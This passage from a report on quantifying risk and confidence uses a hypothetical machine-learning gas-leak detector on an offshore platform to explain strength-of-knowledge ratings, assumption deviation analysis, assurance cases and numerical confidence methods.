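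A weak rating matters more for some inputs than for others, so Flage and Aven combine it with a judgement of sensitivity. Sensitivity is significant if a fairly small change in an input would alter a conclusion, such as whether the risk meets an acceptance criterion, and minor if only an unrealistically large change would. They describe a case in which two sources of data give very different expected numbers of gas leaks. On the imaginary platform, one source might give 0.1 leaks a year and another 0.6. If the model and the shutdown fail independently, the calculated frequency of fatal accidents is either 0.0001 or 0.0006 a year, and the company's limit of 0.0005 lies between the two.

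They also recommend looking separately at vulnerability, which is the risk given that an initiating event has happened. Once a leak has started, the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 1,000 if the failures are independent and 1 in 50 if the detectors cause many of them. Doubts about the detectors may seem to matter little when the risk is measured over a whole year, because leaks are rare.

### Rating the gas model

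Suppose the estimate that the model misses 1 leak in 10 is based on 40 small gas releases in July, four of which it missed. An assessor might rate the knowledge behind the accident frequency as follows.

| Criterion | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | Weak | Engineers can roughly simulate how gas spreads around the equipment, but nobody can predict which leaks the learned model will miss |
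| Data | Moderate | The crew recorded the 40 results carefully, but they cover only small leaks in summer weather |
| Assumptions | Weak | The calculation treats the model and the shutdown as independent, although both read the same detectors |
| Experts | Moderate | The supplier and the platform's safety engineers agree about July but not about January |

The overall rating is weak, and either of the two weak criteria would have been enough to make it so. The company can easily improve the assumption by investigating the detectors or buying separate ones. The first criterion is harder to improve. As long as nobody can predict the mistakes of a large neural network, that criterion will probably stay weak, and so will the overall rating, whether the crew carries out 40 releases or 40,000. The overall rating would then not reflect how much the company had learned from the testing, so the company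 would do better to look at the four ratings separately.

Other researchers average the criteria instead. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, score each criterion from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) and add a fifth, the competence of the experts. Understanding of the phenomena has a weight of 0.42, agreement and competence have 0.16 each, and data and assumptions have 0.13 each. An average of up to 1.6 counts as weak, and anything above 2.3 as strong. If the gas model's assessors are highly competent, the average is

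0.42 × 1 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.13 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.16 × 3 = 1.61

which is just enough for a moderate rating. The same judgements therefore produce a weak rating under one rule and a moderate one under the other. The score passes the threshold because of the experts' competence, which does nothing to make the model's mistakes more predictable.

Averaging also lets good marks make up for a bad assumption. An assessment with top marks for everything except its assumptions would score 2.74 and count as strong, although one false assumption can invalidate a result however good the data are. For a decision about people's lives, the stricter rule seems safer, even if it will label nearly every new technology weak.

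Another weakness of the gas model's assessment is that so little of the knowledge behind it concerns this particular platform. To improve risk assessment, Aven and Kristensen (2019) distinguish general knowledge about offshore installations from specific knowledge about the installation in question and its operation. Langdalen (2020) gives an example from emergency medicine, where general knowledge covers what can go wrong with patients and why, while specific knowledge covers whether a particular ambulance service has put the necessary training in place and whether that training works.

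A supplier that has installed gas models on twenty platforms may know very well that dirt blocks detectors and that learned models do worse on unfamiliar data, but not know whether the detectors on this platform are dirty or how the wind moves around this deck. Engineers often have to rely on general knowledge, and the 2024 edition of NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian petroleum industry's main standard for risk assessment, sets conditions for doing so. According to *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025), engineers may use simplified methods for a new design if it lies inside a "validity envelope". For one explosion method, the envelope includes the size of the area, its ventilation and the type of gas. A similar envelope for a learned model would be harder to define, because similar inputs can produce very different outputs.

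### The pedigree of a number

Rating schemes of this kind predate Flage and Aven's. In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published NUSAP, a notation for the numbers that scientists give to policymakers. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The gas model's miss rate could be written in NUSAP like this:

| Part | Entry for the gas model |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 0.1 |
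| Unit | Missed leaks per leak |
| Spread | 0.03 to 0.24, a 95 percent confidence interval from 40 releases |
| Assessment | An expert's judgement of reliability: fair for summer, probably too optimistic for winter |
| Pedigree | Scores for the way people produced the number |

Statisticians already report the numeral, the unit and the spread. In its guidance, PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains that the spread covers inexactness, while the assessment adds unreliability and the pedigree adds ignorance. Analysts commonly score the pedigree on how closely the measured quantity resembles the one they want, how much observation supports it, how sound the method was and whether anyone has validated the result. The gas model would score poorly on resemblance, since a small planned release on a calm day is a poor substitute for a burst pipe in a storm. Flage and Aven's question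 about reliable data could miss this weakness, because the July data are reliable. In a later version, Aven also asks for relevant data.

NUSAP applies to each number separately, so it helps find the weak parts of a calculation. For example, the platform's leak frequency and valve failure rate might have a good pedigree while the miss rate has a poor one. Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, tried the system in four case studies and found that it also worked for complex models and their assumptions. These cases concerned environmental assessment, so they are only indirect evidence that NUSAP would help in a control room.

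### When an assumption turns out to be false

Assessors have long used sensitivity analysis to see how a result would change if an input were different. Under Aven's concept of assumption deviation risk, they also consider how far reality might depart from each assumption, how likely that is, what would follow, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, developed a way to build this into a numerical analysis. Assessors using their method ask what could make the assumption fail, what would drive those causes, whether it has failed before, and what evidence suggests that it could.

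Bani-Mustafa and colleagues add a calculation. They ask experts how far the true value of an input, *p*ₜ, may lie from the assumed value, *p*:

D = (pₜ − p) / p

They then work out the margin, μ, the most the input can change, in relative terms, before the calculated risk reaches the limit. If D exceeds μ, the assumption could change the decision.

On the platform, the assumed values give 0.0001 accidents a year, and the limit is 0.0005. Because the calculation multiplies its factors, the result would reach the limit if either the model's miss rate or the shutdown's failure rate alone were five times as high as assumed. μ is therefore 400 percent for each. Three assumptions are worth checking.

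| Assumption | Possible deviation | Accidents per year | Likelihood | Knowledge behind this judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data cover winter conditions | The model misses 3 leaks in 10 during the winter half of the year, or 2 in 10 overall | 0.0002 | High, since all the tests took place in July | Weak, since nobody has winter results |
| The operator acts on every warning | The operator ignores 1 warning in 5 | 0.00028 | Moderate, and higher after many false alarms | Moderate, from logs of responses to older alarms |
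| The model and the shutdown fail independently | The shutdown fails in 1 of every 5 leaks that the model misses | 0.002 | 10 percent, in the assessor's judgement | Weak, since nobody has studied how the detectors fail |

The winter assumption is the most likely of the three to be false, but the accident frequency would stay below the limit if it were. Only the independence assumption could push the frequency above the limit by itself. If it is false, the frequency would rise by 1,900 percent, while the margin allows a rise of only 400 percent. The company should therefore investigate this assumption first, even though the assessor considers it unlikely to be false.

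Checking one assumption at a time can miss errors that exceed the limit only in combination. If the model misses 2 leaks in 10 and the shutdown fails in 3 of every 100 demands, both values are well within their margins, but together they produce 0.0006 accidents a year, which is over the limit. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues accept this drawback to keep the analysis manageable. They also leave out assumptions about the structure of a risk model, such as a missing branch in an event tree, because changing one input cannot represent them.

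They tried the method on a study by the French energy company EDF of river flooding at a nuclear power plant. One of the study's ten assumptions was that engineers could extrapolate the probability of extreme floods from data on smaller ones. EDF's experts thought it 50 percent likely that this was wrong and that the true value could be 50 percent higher. An increase of 24 percent would have been enough to exceed the safety limit. Under the method, four of the ten assumptions, including this one, were very critical, four were not very critical and two were not critical. The researchers chose the safety limit only for illustration, so the results do not show whether the plant is safe.

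All four assumptions in the middle class were conservative, meaning they exaggerated the risk. Conservative assumptions do little harm when a company compares a risk with a limit, but they can mislead it when it compares two risks. With shared detectors, gas leaks appear to cause 0.002 fatal accidents a year on the platform, far more than the 0.0003 from helicopter flights. The leak figure assumes that every leak that isn't isolated kills someone. If only 1 in 10 did, leaks would cause 0.0002 fatal accidents a year, and helicopter flights would be the larger danger.

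NORSOK Z-013 now includes a similar check that combines the sensitivity of the result, the probability of a deviation and the strength of knowledge. The 2024 edition also adds strength-of-knowledge ratings when hazards are first listed, in line with the definition of risk that the Norwegian regulator adopted in 2015. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues, who work at the same university as Aven and Flage, consider this a significant step, but note that companies may follow the standard to varying degrees.

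No such check can cover an assumption the assessor hasn't noticed. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* calls these tacit assumptions, and gives the example of a belief about how a system works that influences a probability but is never written down. An assessor of the gas model might take for granted that the supplier never updates the software remotely.

### Surprises

False assumptions are one source of what *Black Swans* calls a surprise relative to someone's knowledge. The guide describes three kinds of black swan, all with serious consequences. Some events are unknown to everyone. Others are known to some people but missing from the risk assessment. For example, the supplier's engineers may know that the gas model responds badly to a certain brand of detector, while the platform's assessors have never heard of the problem. The third kind consists of events that the assessors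 listed but ignored because they judged the probability to be so low.

Serious accidents are often unforeseen combinations of familiar events. The guide cites the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a blowout at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Risk analysts routinely consider blowouts, but this one combined several failures. The crew misjudged a pressure test and missed signs of fluid entering the well, the system for diverting gas was overwhelmed, and a valve that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well failed.

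According to the guide, events unknown to everyone are not so likely in the petroleum industry, where knowledge is strong and experience is long. This doesn't apply to learned models, which have a short record in that industry.

Knowledge rated as strong can still be wrong, because the rating reflects only how well people can currently justify a belief. Until about 1960, experts accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments supported this. But the experiments had used too little gas, and later trials with larger amounts showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode outdoors. An assessor in the 1950s who applied the four criteria might have found relevant data, a reasonable assumption and broad agreement, and rated the knowledge as strong. The platform's tests have the same weakness, since the crew can safely release only small amounts of gas.

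### Good data, strong knowledge and a good assessment

The strength of knowledge differs from the quality of the data or of the assessment itself. The July tests could have accurate measurements and no recording errors and still give little support to a claim about January. Engineers may have strong knowledge of a simple valve from physics and long experience, even if some of its maintenance records are untidy.

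Wilson and colleagues stress that a weak rating is not a criticism of the assessor. An assessment that uses sound methods on scarce data can be better than one with plenty of data and undisclosed assumptions. Suppose one assessor of the gas model reports weak knowledge and lists the shared detectors, the missing winter tests and the disagreement with the supplier. A colleague who has access to twice as many test releases reports strong knowledge and mentions none of these problems. The first assessment is more useful to the company, although its rating is lower.

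Aven judges the assessment itself by reliability and validity. An assessment is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it describes what it is meant to describe. If the aim is to estimate accident frequency accurately, risk assessments generally fail these tests when the uncertainties are large. Aven therefore aims instead to describe what the assessors know and don't know. An assessment of the gas model can do that even if its accident frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, provided that the company learns how weak the basis for it was. This standard is easier to meet, but an assessor could use it to excuse any bad estimate by pointing out that the knowledge behind it was rated weak.

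### Whether the probability already contains the knowledge

A Bayesian can object that adding the strength of knowledge is unnecessary, since K is already part of P(A | K). *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) describes the full Bayesian procedure. The analyst would treat the gas model's miss rate as fixed but unknown, give it a starting ("prior") distribution, and update that distribution with test results.

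This procedure gives the valve a narrow distribution, because it is based on 30,000 demands, and the smoke detector a wide one, because it is based on a guess. The analyst can also include doubts about assumptions, as in the earlier calculation of 0.00029 accidents a year, which included a 10 percent chance of shared detector failures. A Bayesian analyst can also calculate which test would be most useful, which isn't possible with a verbal rating such as "weak".

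Aven agrees that an assessor can always assign a probability. But a reader can't see from the number what the assessor conditioned it on, and may take it to reflect more knowledge than the assessor had. Publishing the whole distribution only partly solves this problem, because the distribution also depends on K. If the July tests are the only data and the assessor assumes that all leaks are alike, more July tests will narrow the distribution for the miss rate even if the model misses most leaks in January. The width reflects the number of test releases and doesn't show whether the assumption is right.

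The Bayesian can answer by adding a separate miss rate for winter, with its own wide distribution. This is a good answer once someone has thought of winter, but the new distribution also needs a justification. Aven gives the example of an assessor who knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and that its most likely value is one half. Many distributions fit this description, and choosing one means adding information that the assessor doesn't have. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect the available knowledge when catastrophic events are rare and uncertainty is large.

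Part of the dispute is about reporting. A Bayesian who publishes the distributions, lists the assumptions and explains where the priors came from has given the decision-maker most of what Aven asks for. Few decision-makers will read all of that, but a rating with a sentence of reasons for each criterion is a workable substitute. The rating also lets the assessor record a doubt that is too vague for the calculation, such as a suspicion that the gas model has fitted a quirk of the July data. However, the rating is one more judgement, and a vaguer one than a probability. Aven would have assessors use both ratings and probabilities.

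The two approaches can still lead to different decisions. A company that looks only at the expected frequency would accept the gas model, because 0.00029 accidents a year is below its limit of 0.0005. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, a talk on food risks, Aven (2019) set two conditions for calling something safe: the probabilities of undesirable events must be small enough, and the knowledge behind them must be strong enough. The gas model meets the first condition but probably not the second, because of its weak rating.

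## Judging confidence through a structured safety argument

A company that receives a weak rating for the gas model knows it should be careful, but can't tell from the rating which conclusions depend on the missing winter tests. To find out, it can ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

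Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the structured safety argument to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and many rules were out of date before or soon after they took effect. Britain then began requiring operators to assess their own hazards and choose suitable controls, and later extended this approach to railways and offshore oil and gas. Diemert and Weber (2025) write in *Certus* that an assurance case is also central to ISO/PAS 8800, a recent standard for AI in road vehicles.

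### From the top claim to the evidence

An assurance case breaks a top claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The first step of a case for the platform might look like this.

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Gas leaks cause fewer than 0.0005 fatal accidents a year |
| Sub-claims | The platform has at most 0.1 leaks a year; the gas model misses at most 1 leak in 10; the operator acts on every warning; the shutdown fails in at most 1 leak in 100 |
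| Side-claim | The model and the shutdown fail independently, so it is correct to multiply these figures |
| Evidence | Leak records, test releases, alarm logs and maintenance records |
| Defeater | Dirt could block the detectors that the model and the shutdown share |

The sub-claims support the top claim, and the side-claim explains why they are enough. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a method, Assurance 2.0, that allows only six kinds of step. The step in the table is a calculation. A decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as summer leaks and winter leaks, and its side-claim is that the parts cover the whole claim. A substitution replaces a claim with another that is easier to test.

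Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The author first states only the measurement, for example that the gas model missed 4 of 40 releases in July, and then what it means, for example that the model misses about 1 real leak in 10. Few people would dispute the measurement, but the interpretation depends on a side-claim that the July releases resemble real leaks. Bloomfield and Rushby find that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

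A defeater is a doubt or objection that would overturn a step in the argument if true. "The model may miss more leaks in winter" is a defeater for the side-claim about the July releases. The company can refute it with good results from winter releases, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer matters. It can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt, provided it can show the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small doubts can add up. For example, a hundred minor warnings from a program that checks software might be unacceptable even if ten might be acceptable.

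An assurance case is useful mainly because it records why people believe a system is safe and what would prove them wrong. The event tree's result depended on clean detectors, but nothing in the result showed this. In an assurance case, the author has to write that condition down and defend it. The crew's representatives can then challenge it, and an engineer who wants to move the detectors five years later can look up which claims depend on their positions. Searching for defeaters also counters confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly evidence that supports what one already believes.

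But a well-organised argument can also create unwarranted confidence. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, points out that people feel confident when information is coherent and easy to process, whether or not it is true. Haugen therefore objects to accepting a justification because it seems "very reasonable", a judgement that depends largely on what the assessor already believed. Arguments often stop at compliance with an international standard, because a standard should reflect good industry practice. For AI there may be no established practice to reflect, so Haugen thinks the person making the argument may also have to justify the standard's requirements.

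### True, false or uncertain

Someone still has to decide when the support for a claim is good enough. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) bases that decision on the strength of knowledge. Most of the researchers work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, and Roger Flage is a co-author. They share Aven's concern about bare probabilities, and add that the strength of the knowledge behind a number gets lost when a computer combines that number with others.

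Assessors begin with the claims in the argument that have no further claims beneath them. They treat such a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Knowledge counts as strong only if it meets four criteria, which are adapted from Flage and Aven's to fit individual claims.

| Criterion | What strong knowledge requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence points consistently towards true or false, there is enough of it, it is representative, and assessors have actively looked for counter-evidence |
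| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and assessors have looked for biases and tacit assumptions that could change the conclusion |
| Source | The people who supplied the evidence are trustworthy and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified it |
| Method | The method is recognised and people applied it correctly, or qualified independent experts have examined a new method and found it suitable |

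The first two criteria concern what the evidence shows, and the last two concern whether to trust it. The July releases don't represent winter, so they would fail on direction as evidence that the gas model misses at most 1 leak in 10 all year. They could also fail on source if only the supplier had run and checked them.

When the knowledge behind a claim is not strong, assessors may still treat the claim as true if they can control it as an assumption. To do this, they need a reliable way to enforce it, or to notice when it stops being true and respond. If a claim is outside their control, they can make the whole case conditional on someone else ensuring it. The company could disconnect the gas model from outside networks to enforce the assumption that the supplier never updates it remotely. It could monitor the assumption that the operator acts on every warning by adding a second alarm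 that alerts a colleague if nobody responds within a minute. It has no comparable control over how well the model works in January.

If neither route works, the assessors can break the claim into more detailed ones and try again. Otherwise they mark it uncertain.

They then work upwards using three-valued logic, in which a claim can be true, false or uncertain. A combination of necessary sub-claims is true only if all of them are true, while a combination of alternatives is true if at least one is, even if the others are uncertain. The new part of the method is the rule for a step's justification, which Bloomfield and Rushby would call its side-claim.

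| Sub-argument | Justification | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| False | True | False |
| Uncertain | True | Uncertain |
| True, false or uncertain | Uncertain or false | Uncertain |

The conclusion takes the value of the sub-argument only if the justification is true. Otherwise the conclusion is uncertain, whatever the sub-argument's value. Suppose the gas model misses most of the test releases, and the crew then discovers that they released the wrong gas. Neither this poor result nor a good one would show whether the model can detect natural gas. If the rule treated the justification as one more necessary sub-claim, a false justification would make the conclusion false, and the company would reject the model because of a faulty test.

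### The crack detector

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. Since they have no direct evidence for this, they substitute the claim that the tool finds about as many cracks in a set of test images as experts do.

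They consider the knowledge behind the substitute claim strong because the test result was clear and statistically valid, and because they trusted the people and methods that produced it. But the substitution is justified only if experts' performance on the images represents their performance on site, which depends on three further points.

| Point | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test images resemble the images collected during inspections | True | The authors suppose strong knowledge for the sake of the example |
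| The close-up images cover at least the areas planned for inspection in person | Assumed true | The inspectors can control and check this |
| Experts might find more cracks on site than in images (a defeater) | Uncertain | The knowledge is too weak to confirm or refute it |

The uncertain defeater makes the justification uncertain, and therefore the top claim too. The good test result can't compensate for this. If the tool and the experts each find 80 of 100 cracks in the images, the tool is as good as an expert working from photographs. An expert on site might find 95 by touching the surface or looking from another angle.

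The inspectors could test the defeater by having experts examine some of the photographed areas in person. If the experts found no more cracks than in the images, the defeater would be false, and the top claim could become true. If they found many more, the top claim would still be uncertain under the rule, because a false justification shows only that the image test was a poor substitute for inspection on site. To conclude that the tool is worse than an expert on site, the assessors would have to add the new result as direct evidence against the top claim.

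### What a confidence of 0.77 leaves out

The rule can be turned into a calculation, although Hafver and colleagues warn against doing so. Let P(A) be the probability that the sub-argument holds and P(B) the probability that its justification is true. If a probability of 0.5 stands for complete ignorance, the probability of the conclusion is

P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

Suppose the assessors are 95 percent confident that the crack detector matches experts on the images, and 60 percent confident that the images are a fair test of experts. Then

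P(C) = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77

Of the 0.77, 0.20 comes from giving ignorance a value of one half, so more than a quarter of the figure rests on no evidence, though a manager might read it as fairly good support. A perfectly justified test with a less convincing result, where P(A) is 0.77 and P(B) is 1, would also give 0.77. In that case the company should improve or retest the tool, while in the original case it should send experts to the site, and the manager can't tell from the figure which is needed.

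The formula also gives a strange result when the evidence is unfavorable. If P(A) is 0.1 and the justification is certain, the conclusion has a probability of 0.1. If the assessors begin to doubt the justification and lower P(B) to 0.5, the conclusion's probability rises to 0.30. The rise makes sense as a statement of belief, since bad results from a doubtful test are less damning, but it would be a poor reason to put the tool into service.

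Hafver and colleagues see one possible use for the formula, which is finding the doubts that most affect the conclusion. They still advise against using it because the probabilities look more precise than the knowledge can support.

### Probabilities for a sound argument

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that numbers can mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can also mislead, as when officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore keep probabilities but use them last, after assessors have checked that the argument is logically sound and that they have dealt with every defeater. Assessors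 then state how confident they are in each claim, mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would be worth obtaining.

For a step with a side-claim, they multiply the confidence in the sub-claims by the confidence in the side-claim. For the crack detector, this gives 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, because their rule does not count ignorance as confidence.

How to combine confidence in several sub-claims depends on how the sub-claims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three sub-claims whose confidences are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

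| Relation between the sub-claims | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.612 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, and the parts matter equally | 0.85 |
| The strongest line of support already covers everything the others do | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole claim in a different, independent way | 0.997 |

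The last figure is one minus the product of the doubts (1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.997). The same three judgements can therefore justify either modest confidence or near-certainty, depending on how assessors judge dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several relations when assessors are unsure which applies.

In a reworked example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the claim is that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company must detect new cyberattacks (estimated confidence 48 percent), revise its safety case (81 percent) and then remove the system (56 percent). Each step depends on the one before, so multiplying the confidences gives about 22 percent for the whole claim.

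Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of side-claims can lower confidence too much. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90 percent. Together they give 99.5 percent. The assessors are 90 percent confident in the side-claim that the two methods are different enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get just under 90 percent. This is less than testing gave by itself, although a second method that repeated the first would not have lowered confidence.

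They recommend a Bayesian network when claims depend on each other in more complicated ways. Their example concerns software tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each test result is correct. Using invented probabilities, they calculate 99.5 percent confidence in software that passes its tests, even though faulty software would pass a third of the time. The same assumptions made the software 98.5 percent likely to be correct before testing, so passing the tests added only one percentage point.

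Assessors can also use their confidence in an argument to calculate risk, by averaging the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by that confidence. The figure of 0.00029 accidents a year given earlier for the platform is an average of this kind.

### Keeping uncertainty apart from disbelief

A single probability doesn't show whether an assessor has evidence against a claim or just has little evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose a camera gives an unclear view of a traffic light. An assessor might assign 0.5 to "red", 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "any colour". The belief in red is 0.5, but its plausibility is 1, because none of the evidence counts against it. The theory has rules for combining evidence from separate sources, but researchers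 disagree about which rule to use, especially when sources conflict.

Subjective logic is a related system. An assessor's opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, and a base rate *a*, the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. From *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, and a constant *W* that is usually 2, the opinion is

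b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

The expected probability is b + au, where b is the belief, a is the base rate and u is the uncertainty. The July releases, with 36 warnings and 4 misses, give a belief of 0.86, a disbelief of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.05 for the next release. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of a warning is 0.88.

The crack detector's 0.77 can be written as a belief of 0.57, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.40. This answers part of the complaint about the single figure, because a manager can see that lack of knowledge is a much bigger problem than bad results.

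*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to a whole argument diagram. Assessors give an opinion on each piece of evidence. For each step in the argument, they give one opinion on how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true and another on how credible it is if the premise is false. These two opinions are the step's explicit warrant, or justification. Assessors also choose how to combine several premises, for example by requiring all of them or by merging independent evidence for the same claim.

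In the worked example, three pieces of evidence support two safety goals. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the top goal has only 0.86 belief and 0.14 uncertainty, because every step adds a little doubt. With more realistic evidence, it has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Herd and colleagues can trace these figures to the evidence or step that weakens the result.

However, more July releases would shrink the uncertainty in this formula, just as they would narrow a Bayesian distribution, without adding any knowledge about January. The assessor has to represent that doubt in the warrant, which is again a matter of judgement. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their operations assume independent evidence, which is often unrealistic when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model.

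### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve earlier methods that used Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and similar ideas to calculate confidence. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods.

In one method, good evidence about most hazards could hide missing evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards, where the whole argument scored 0.801 for sufficiency. They then supposed that the proof for one hazard was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises into the software. The score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable.

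They also merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score dropped to 0.079. That figure seems to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. The method's own formula gives 0.555. The objection still holds in a weaker form, since regrouping hazards on paper shouldn't lower confidence from 0.765 to 0.555 either.

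Another counterexample concerned an airport X-ray scanner. A mathematical proof strongly supported the claim that its software was correct, but a test failed. The method, based on subjective logic, assigned 49 percent belief and 49 percent disbelief to the software claim, but 90 percent belief to the claim that the scanner was safe. Engineers would normally investigate a failed test before putting such a machine into service, but the 90 percent figure could lead them to skip the investigation.

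In a third case, confidence in a system's safety was about 89 percent when the assessors were 85 percent confident that they had found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85 percent to 0.1 percent, confidence in safety fell only to 86 percent.

Some methods erred in the other direction. Given small doubts about each of 20 hazards, one method produced very low confidence in the whole system, almost the same as for a system with one poorly controlled hazard.

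Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods worked in practice. In the most substantial test, 31 students judged simple arguments, and the method's results differed from their judgements by about one step on a verbal scale. But the developers had tuned the method using the same students' answers.

### How far the newer methods answer them

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these counterexamples involve arguments that assessors should have rejected before calculating anything. If someone has almost no confidence in the list of hazards, the side-claim that the list is complete is not true, and the argument fails. Their arithmetic also handles this case better. With 90 percent confidence in the sub-claims and 0.1 percent in the side-claim, it gives 0.09 percent confidence in safety, while the older method gave 86 percent.

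Bloomfield and Rushby's reply works less well for weak evidence hidden among many hazards. If 19 equally important hazards each have a confidence of 95 percent and one has 5 percent, their averaging rule gives 90.5 percent. They accept that the rule is insensitive to one bad sub-claim, but expect assessors to have rejected such a claim earlier. The protection therefore comes from an assessor's yes-or-no judgement, which is hard to make when the confidence is 70 percent rather than 5. They hope the numbers will draw attention to such borderline claims, but this requires someone to look at each number and not only at the average.

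Subjective logic, as Herd and colleagues use it, solves some of the problems if assessors set it up carefully. They can require every hazard to be controlled, so that a single failure makes the top claim fail. They can also specify that the top claim has no support if the hazard list is incomplete. But when they combine a strong proof with an equally strong failed test, the standard formula for independent evidence still gives about 49 percent belief and 49 percent disbelief. Requiring every hazard to be controlled also brings back the problem of small doubts adding up. With 20 independent hazards and 95 percent confidence that each is controlled, confidence that all of them are is only 36 percent.

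The three-valued method avoids several of the counterexamples because it uses no averages. One hazard with weak evidence makes the top claim uncertain, whether there are 3 hazards or 21, and so does a doubtful hazard list. But the method is worse than probabilities at showing how small doubts accumulate, because it counts a claim backed by strong knowledge as true. If 20 such claims each have an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is wrong, and the assessors would still mark the combination as true.

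None of this shows that any method gives trustworthy results in practice. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar confidence, and whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents. Hafver and colleagues say their method has not yet been tested on real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby support theirs mainly with worked examples, as do Herd and colleagues.

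Diemert and Weber think practitioners rarely use numerical methods partly because the results are hard to interpret. Nobody can easily say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and a non-expert may take 0.93 to mean a 7 percent chance of system failure. The methods also require many inputs and complicated mathematics. Their alternative, Certus, lets assessors use words such as "high" and write their own rules, for example that a claim has very low confidence if either piece of evidence does. This is easier to read, but Certus also has a built-in averaging rule that would combine 19 items rated "very high" and one rated "zero" into "high".

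### When one doubt blocks acceptance

Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains in it. This is sensible for the shared detectors, which could raise the platform's accident frequency twentyfold. As a general policy, it could block almost every AI component, since assessors can usually think of some condition that nobody has tested. It could also tempt a company under pressure to relabel an awkward doubt as an assumption it can control. Bloomfield and Rushby's category of residual doubts allows assessors to accept an argument with some doubts remaining, but someone must then show that each doubt is negligible.

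The company can also make a weaker claim that its evidence does support. Suppose it fits separate detectors for the shutdown, and engineers can show that the July releases resemble real summer leaks. The 40 results are too few to establish that the model misses at most 1 leak in 10, but they give good support for at most 1 in 4. If the company counts on no warnings at all in the winter half of the year, the average miss rate is at most 0.625, and the accident frequency is at most

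0.1 × 0.625 × 0.01 = 0.000625 per year

This is slightly above the limit of 0.0005, so the company would need either winter tests or a more reliable shutdown.

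## Assessing the whole system of people, barriers and organisation

Winter tests would show the company how many leaks the gas model misses in the cold, but not whether the operator still believes the warnings after a month of false ones, or who cleans the detectors. Ringstad and colleagues criticise AI risk assessments that test a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions and leave out the work routines it will be part of. Specialists in system safety go further and argue that serious accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

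### Accidents without a broken part

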